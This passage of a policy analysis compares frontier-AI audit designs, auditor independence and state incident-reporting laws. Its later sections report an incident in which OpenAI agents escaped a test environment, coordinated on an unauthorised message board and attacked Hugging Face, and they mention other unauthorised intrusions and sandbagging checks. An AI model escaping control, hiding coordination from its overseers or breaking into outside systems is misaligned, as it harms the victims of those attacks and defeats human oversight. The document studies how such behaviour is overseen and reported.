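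The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and public statements about safety. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. This is odd, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

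**Access.** The company must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The clause does not mention interviewing staff or using a model, though an auditor could argue that a model counts as material. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provision also lists personnel and systems, which avoids that argument.

**Security limits.** The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The law does not require these limits to be reasonable. An auditor who read thousands of pages in a supervised room and left without notes would struggle to write a detailed report. The duty to grant access presumably stops a company from making the work impossible, but a court might have to decide which limits do that.

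The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements to address any deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them real authority. The report lists everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used, and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

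"Substantially" leaves room for judgement. A company that ran 19 of 20 promised tests might get a favourable conclusion, although the missing test would still be a violation that the Attorney General could pursue.

**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if officials hold them. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of these documents, but the audit clause gives officials no right to obtain them.

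The act requires the company to keep the full report for at least five years but does not require the auditor to keep its notes, so a later investigator might find the conclusion without the evidence for it.

The company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But it can already be penalized for breaking its own framework, so the Attorney General could use a published finding of a deviation to start seeking a penalty.

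The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems". That overstates what the law requires, because an auditor could comply by reviewing documents without querying a model.

### Three designs compared

The FRONTIER Act includes a compliance audit much like the Illinois one, except that the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework. For the very largest developers, the bill adds an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

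An IVO judges whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as a level at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail.

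No one can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and the definition includes no method for weighing deaths against economic gains. The result will therefore depend heavily on the IVO's judgement and on the Commerce Department's rules. A very useful model can also pass the test with a risk that many people would find intolerable.

The procedure is much tighter than in Illinois. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot redact the government's copy. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If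 it finds that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill does not directly oblige a company to make the recommended corrections, but it requires the department to write rules on when correction is mandatory.

AB 1 takes a third approach: the state would place evaluators inside large developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Their access to meetings, messages and models would determine what they could detect. Their main advantage would be that they could learn of a decision before the company carried it out.

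| | Compliance audit (Illinois) | Adequacy assessment (FRONTIER Act) | Embedded evaluator (AB 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company do what the law and its framework require? | Do its safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? | What risks is the company taking as it works? |
| Timing | Yearly | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Continuous |
| Can detect | Skipped tests, missing approvals, false claims of compliance | Weak tests, badly chosen thresholds, neglected risks | Shortcuts and changes of plan, including some that leave no record |
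| Likely to miss | Dangers that a weak framework allows; breaches in records nobody sampled | Concealed projects; fast changes the IVO has not heard about | Work outside the evaluators' access; habits they have come to accept as normal |

### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Calder AI, promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before using it internally. If a model correctly answers at least 100 of 200 laboratory questions, Calder will restrict access to it.

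On 4 March, Calder's testers ask the customer version of a new model each question once, without tools. The model answers 72 (36%) correctly. The head of safety approves it on 6 March, and 300 engineers start using it on 9 March.

A compliance auditor would ask for:

- the version of the framework in force on those dates;
- the dated test log and the score;
- evidence that the model tested was the one the engineers received;
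- the signed approval;
- the access log showing when internal use began.

These records are in order. Calder ran the test before internal use, and the score was below the threshold, so it passes the compliance audit.

An IVO would want the same records, along with the questions, the model's answers, the test settings and Calder's reasons for choosing a threshold of 50%. It would also interview the testers and ask for a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Of the answers the testers counted as failures, 38 were wrong and 90 were refusals. The IVO repeats the test on the version without refusals, with a search tool, and the model gets 118 right, or 59%, which is above Calder's threshold. Although Calder kept its promise, it fails the adequacy assessment because it gave 300 people a model that it should have restricted.

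An embedded evaluator would follow the training schedule, the test plans, staff messages about the test and the list of people with access to unfinished versions. The evaluator could have objected to testing the customer version on 4 March, five days before the engineers got the model, and might also have noticed that a small team had been using a half-trained version to write code since February. That use may have broken Calder's promise, depending on what counts as internal use. A compliance auditor would discover it only by asking for access logs that covered unfinished models.

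A company can also pass the adequacy assessment and fail the compliance audit. If Calder had tested the model thoroughly and found it harmless, but only two days after the engineers started using it, Calder would have broken its promise even though the risk was low. The breach would still be worth reporting because the next model may be more dangerous.

Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they can also miss a violation because it falls outside their sample. Suppose Calder promised 40 tests in a year and skipped two. An auditor who checked ten of the 40 at random would miss both skipped tests about 56% of the time. To cut that chance to 10%, the auditor would have to check 27.

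### Levels of access

The IVO found Calder's problem because it could use a version of the model without refusals. Casper and colleagues made the general case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, auditors can only send a model prompts and read its replies, much as a customer does. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its code, training data and internal results.

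An auditor with only black-box access often cannot tell why a model failed a test. With the weights, the auditor can train away the model's refusals and see what it does then, or check its internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. From logs, the auditor can see which tests the company ran and which scores it left out of its report. By interviewing staff, the auditor can learn whether they follow the written procedure or work around it.

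Deeper access increases the risk of theft, because each outsider who can reach a model's weights gives thieves another way they could steal them. Companies therefore have a good case for some of the security limits that Illinois allows. One technical solution is a secure computing environment where an auditor can run private tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have helped to test such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

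### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading AI developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
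|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, wider interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
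| AAL-3 | Several years; full model internals, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

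The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, its authors thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the two highest levels possibly in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which Illinois counts a company as a large frontier developer. Cost is therefore a weak argument against requiring AAL-2.

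The Illinois law does not match any single level of this scale. Its auditors may see more internal documents than an AAL-1 audit normally involves, but the law does not guarantee them even the model queries that AAL-1 requires. The FRONTIER Act promises IVOs access closer to that of AAL-2, and its continuing monitoring resembles AAL-3. An embedded evaluator could follow major decisions as they happened, as in AAL-3, but would also need full access to the models to reach that level.

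Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. The upper levels also remain largely untried. But the paper is useful on the limits of audits, because it explains how an auditor can be right about everything he or she examined and still mislead people about the company:

- The auditor may examine a well-protected public model while the company uses a riskier one internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.
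- The company may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- The public service may be secure while the stored weights are poorly protected.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole and to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, so that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A report under the Illinois law has no expiry date, so a company could publish a favourable one in June, replace the model in July and leave the report on its website until the following year.

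### What outside reviews have found

No company has yet undergone the audit that Illinois will require, so the evidence comes from voluntary reviews. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers could strongly influence when reviews took place, what they covered and what became public, and some did not name the evaluators they had used.

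METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report would count as among the first AAL-1 audits under the paper's definition. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, but disagreed with parts of the supporting argument. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before its release. OpenAI followed some of their recommendations and rejected others.

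OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company found something its rival had not emphasised, but because they compete, neither is an independent auditor of the other.

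These reviews led to useful corrections, and none found that a company had broken its own framework. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence of compliance, because the companies had agreed to the reviews and most of the work examined models or risk arguments, not whether staff had kept the company's promises. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack looked more closely at what had happened inside a developer, but it began only after the agents had broken into another company.

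## Who approves, assigns and pays the auditors

The Illinois law bans financial ties and result-based fees, but it still lets a large frontier developer choose and pay its own auditor and replace that auditor the following year.

Suppose an auditing firm has four AI developers as clients, each paying $1.5 million a year. If it reports that one of them skipped a safety test and that client leaves, the firm loses a quarter of its revenue. The auditor can see this without anyone offering a bribe or even mentioning the next contract. Auditors also have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But an auditor who offends a client may lose the contract within months, while a scandal that damages its reputation may never happen.

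### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile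 plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
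- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges visit a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

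Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report false compliance, which implies a rate of about 6%. Their readings were also higher, which closed between 50% and 70% of the average gap between audits and back-checks under the old system.

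Nine auditing firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

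The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could still pay an assigned auditor on the side, and an auditor would still profit from being known as lenient if plants chose their own auditors.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of companies. A state could charge each large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic similarly suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators remain "financially independent of any given developer" (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, 2026).

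Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 auditing firms. With five developers and three qualified auditors, a draw would soon send the same auditor back to the same company, and past employment would rule out some pairings. But randomness may not matter much, because developers would still be unable to choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one if a public official assigned auditors deliberately.

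Back-checks suit compliance audits better than adequacy assessments, because they need something that two people can measure in the same way. Two laboratories that test the same waste water should get similar results. A second AI auditor could confirm that a developer ran a promised test on the date it gave, or rerun the test with the same settings. But two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and if the state docked an auditor's pay for differing from a colleague, auditors would learn to agree with each other. Because there are so few companies, a regulator could recheck every audit instead of one in five.

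The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished violations. Better auditors would achieve much less if the agency they reported to did not act on the results.

### Who chooses under each law

| Design | Who approves the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Developer | Developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer |
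| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody | Developer | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Commerce Department, by licence | Developer, from the licensed IVOs | Developer, under federal conflict-of-interest rules |
| California AB 1 | The state | The state | Not specified in its author's summary |
| Gujarat experiment | Regulator, by certification | Random draw | Central pool |

Illinois has fewer safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment, when the regulator at least certified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client. Illinois auditors will probably be more expert and more visible, which may help, but they will have the same reason to please the client.

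Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither requires AI developers to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements". The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers need not hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the framework as voluntary.

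SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors become independent verification organizations (IVOs) and how they can lose that status. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

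AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board already supervises them. In 2025, the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

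The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would regulate IVOs more closely. An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence, seriously departed from its plan or used obsolete methods.

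AB 1 departs furthest from the auditor-client relationship because the state would assign the embedded evaluators. If the state also controls their pay and decides when they leave, AB 1 will be the closest of these laws to the Gujarat reform.

### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is a group that proposes it and campaigns for it. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, including from AI laboratories, so it has no obvious financial stake in lenient audits, though it does have an interest in its own model succeeding.

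Because statutes go out of date, Fathom wants government to set only the required outcome, such as adequate control of catastrophic risk. Government would license private organisations, called IVOs, which would compete to find the best ways of checking that outcome. An IVO that invented a better test could adopt it without waiting for a new law, and the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work proved unreliable.

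This is a good argument against writing test methods into law, but it is less convincing on competition because the developers are the customers. IVOs could compete by being more accurate, but also by being cheaper, quicker or easier to satisfy. Gujarat's auditors competed on price until many audits were priced below the cost of the required work. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency probably had more business at stake. Almost every frontier AI developer would be a major client for an IVO.

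The threat of losing a licence counteracts this only if the government can recognise bad work. Suppose a strict IVO keeps a developer's yearly risk of disaster at 1%, while a lenient one lets it rise to 3%. The chance of five years without a disaster would be 95% under the strict IVO and 86% (0.97^5) under the lenient one. A regulator that waited for disasters would learn very little about which IVO was better.

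The FRONTIER Act partly solves this. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it has verified exceed acceptable risk, even if no disaster has followed. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives IVOs a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which is the closest any of these American measures comes to a back-check. However, the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments, and without them the Under Secretary would have little basis for revoking a licence.

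The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission in the June version of SB 813 could have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. TechNet, another trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting standards in different states, and pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. These objections are reasonable, although both groups represent companies that would bear the costs. Legislators removed the commission and told the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable. A federal licence would address TechNet's concern better than a California one.

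An early version of SB 813 also rewarded developers for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to prefer the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This protects injured people better but gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

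### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created it as a private nonprofit corporation. It registers these firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

Under the act, the PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors select some of the firm's past audits, partly by risk and partly at random. They read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the conclusion, but do not repeat the whole audit. The PCAOB publishes the failings it finds in individual audits. It publishes criticisms of the firm's quality controls only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months.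 Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

Under this system, companies still hire and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors makes the decision instead of managers. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Inspections have not eliminated poor work. PCAOB staff expected to report significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they had picked many of those audits because they looked risky.

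A similar inspector for AI would take a finished safety audit and check whether the auditor's notes and test results supported the conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would make this possible for IVOs by requiring them to keep their supporting materials for five years and show them to the government on request. Illinois does not require auditors to keep their notes, so an inspector there might have no records to check. California's AB 1405 lets the state investigate alleged misconduct, but a complaint-based system will miss bad audits that suit both the auditor and the client.

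### Are there enough auditors?

In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but auditors are scarce. Only large frontier developers need these audits, so demand will be small at first and a dozen good teams might be enough.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act deal with the shortage of auditors differently. Illinois's audit duty starts in January 2028 whether or not enough auditors are ready. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first adequacy assessments would begin up to a year after the government licensed an IVO that could take a client. The duty would never start if no IVO qualified, but one small IVO would start the year for every very large developer, even if it could serve only one of them. The bill would let IVOs subcontract specialist work, and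 the Government Accountability Office would report every year on their number, capacity and independence. Virginia legislators have ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

Strict independence rules worsen the shortage, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer. The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the whole AI industry but also has developers hire the IVOs. An IVO that earned all its income from three developers would be operating as the bill intended but might not look independent. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much industry money is too much. Pooled funding would largely avoid this problem.

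Audit staff who hope to work for a developer may also go easy on it. AB 1405 originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. US accounting law is stricter about senior jobs. If a member of the audit team becomes a company's chief financial officer, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company until a year has passed. An AI law could apply the same rule to a developer's head of safety. A longer or wider ban would protect independence better, but it might discourage specialists from becoming auditors.

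Embedded evaluators would face a subtler pressure because they would work beside the same people every day. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors did become more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant, so their example is weak evidence of how someone would behave after sharing an office with a developer's staff for a year. Moving evaluators between companies would help, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful.

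Some of the work may also require security clearances. The federal tests for advanced hacking ability are classified, so an auditor without clearance could not examine a model's results on them. The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions do not mention clearances, though the Under Secretary could presumably require them by regulation. States cannot grant federal clearances, so California's evaluators could be unable to see some of the most important evidence. Clearances can take months and are generally limited to US citizens, so requiring them for every auditor would shrink an already small field. Requiring them only for the staff who handle classified tests would make more sense.

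### Legal protection for auditors

A small auditing organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. If people could sue auditors whenever a model they had assessed caused one, few would take the work or find insurance. The FRONTIER Act would therefore give licensed IVOs immunity from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO could not be sued for careless work, however many people died. If it deliberately hid a flaw that let a model destroy $5 billion in property without injuring anyone, the owners would have no claim against it either. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the fines in the same section apply to developers, and the main sanction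 for an IVO is the loss of its licence.

Some protection is necessary, but this goes too far. Legislators could cap damages for honest mistakes and leave IVOs fully liable for deliberate deception, whatever kind of harm it caused. The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence as well as misconduct, nearly the opposite of what the federal bill provides.

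The immunity covers claims over disasters, so it would not stop a developer from suing an IVO for defamation or breach of confidence after a critical report. Auditors may face such a lawsuit much sooner than a claim over a disaster, and even a weak one from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could ruin a small organisation. Protecting good-faith reports would therefore do more to encourage candour than immunity after a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework proposes that evaluators protect confidential information but otherwise remain largely free to publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

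## Reporting safety incidents to the government

A yearly audit may take place months after something goes wrong, so the state laws also require every frontier developer, large or small, to report its most serious failures.

### What a report contains and who sees it

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to name the model, explain the cause or say how it will prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

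Members of the public can use the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This is useful because the victim of an attack by an AI agent may notice it before the developer does. However, officials are required to review developers' reports but not the public's.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The public will therefore not learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025).

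With so few frontier developers, it is hard to write a summary of incident reports that is both anonymous and useful to legislators. They would learn very little from "One developer's agents attacked another company," and a few more details would identify the developer. They would learn more from the individual reports, but officials decide whether to share them.

In Illinois, developers report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the reports are kept similarly confidential. The first yearly summary is due by 1 January 2029 and must include any changes to the law that the agency recommends.

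California's portal gives no figures on the reports received since SB 53 took effect. The first yearly summary may include a count, but a low count would be weak evidence of safety because so few events meet the law's definition of a safety incident.

### Deadlines

California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. AB 1 would cut California's limit to 24 hours, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and Illinois require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AB 1 would give developers one hour when lives are at imminent risk.

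When the reporting period starts also matters. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, while under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to have "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and disables hospital equipment, injuring a patient. On 3 June the developer's engineers find logs that strongly suggest their agent did it, and on 12 June they confirm it. In Illinois the report would be due on 6 June. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 June and had until 27 June to report it.

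Shorter deadlines make first reports less reliable, since engineers may not know within a day which model was responsible or whether it is still active. But officials can help contain an attack, or warn its next target, only while the attack is going on. Requiring a quick first report and a fuller one later is a better way to get accurate information than extending the deadline.

### The attack on Hugging Face

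On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had attacked it with "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that was "even more capable". OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be closed.

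OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and found that roughly 700 agents had worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). According to METR, the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

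According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly looking for information about how it was scored. METR published its findings on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so even a prompt and honest incident report would probably have missed much of what METR found.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. Illinois and New York use essentially the same ones.

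The first clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would have no duty under this clause to tell California until the theft led to death or injury, and by then the spies might have been using the model for months.

Under the second clause, developers must report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". An unsupervised cyberattack can create such a risk, but the clause is most naturally read as requiring that a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has happened. No such disaster was reported at Hugging Face.

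The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, again only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the clause did not apply because no one was killed or injured.

The remaining clause, on deception, requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. The exception for tests is sensible because researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them, and a duty to report every case would discourage that research.

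Each part of this clause is open to argument in the Hugging Face case:

- **Deception.** If the agents hid their message board from OpenAI, that looks like deception. If they used it openly and nobody at the company looked, it was closer to disobedience.
- **The exception for tests.** KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The company could reply that a hacking test invites a model to get around controls of every kind, including its own.
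- **Increased catastrophic risk.** Hundreds of agents cooperating on a real attack seems like good evidence of increased risk. But the law provides no way to measure the increase, and the developer makes the first judgement.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether it did, which seems more accurate. In September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on updating the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. This suggests his office did not expect the existing wording to cover them.

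The same Mission Local article by Pho reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

Legislators narrowed the definition to reduce opposition, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* summarized the result as "no harm, no need to report".

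California investigated the attack anyway and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But the attack was already public when the investigation began, and a secret one might never have led to a case.

### How AB 1 would change the answer

AB 1 would extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, so a developer in OpenAI's position would have to report even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI knew about the attack by 16 July, a 24-hour deadline would have required a report by 17 July, four days before it told the public. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The state's review also recommended wider incident reporting in November, according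 to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

"Loss of control" is hard to define. A coding agent that deletes a file after its user told it not to has, in a small way, escaped control. Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission. That rule would cover the Hugging Face and German website incidents and those at Anthropic and Meta, and nobody would have to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. The rule would not cover agents that took over the developer's own computers, so the law would need a separate clause for those.

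### Near misses

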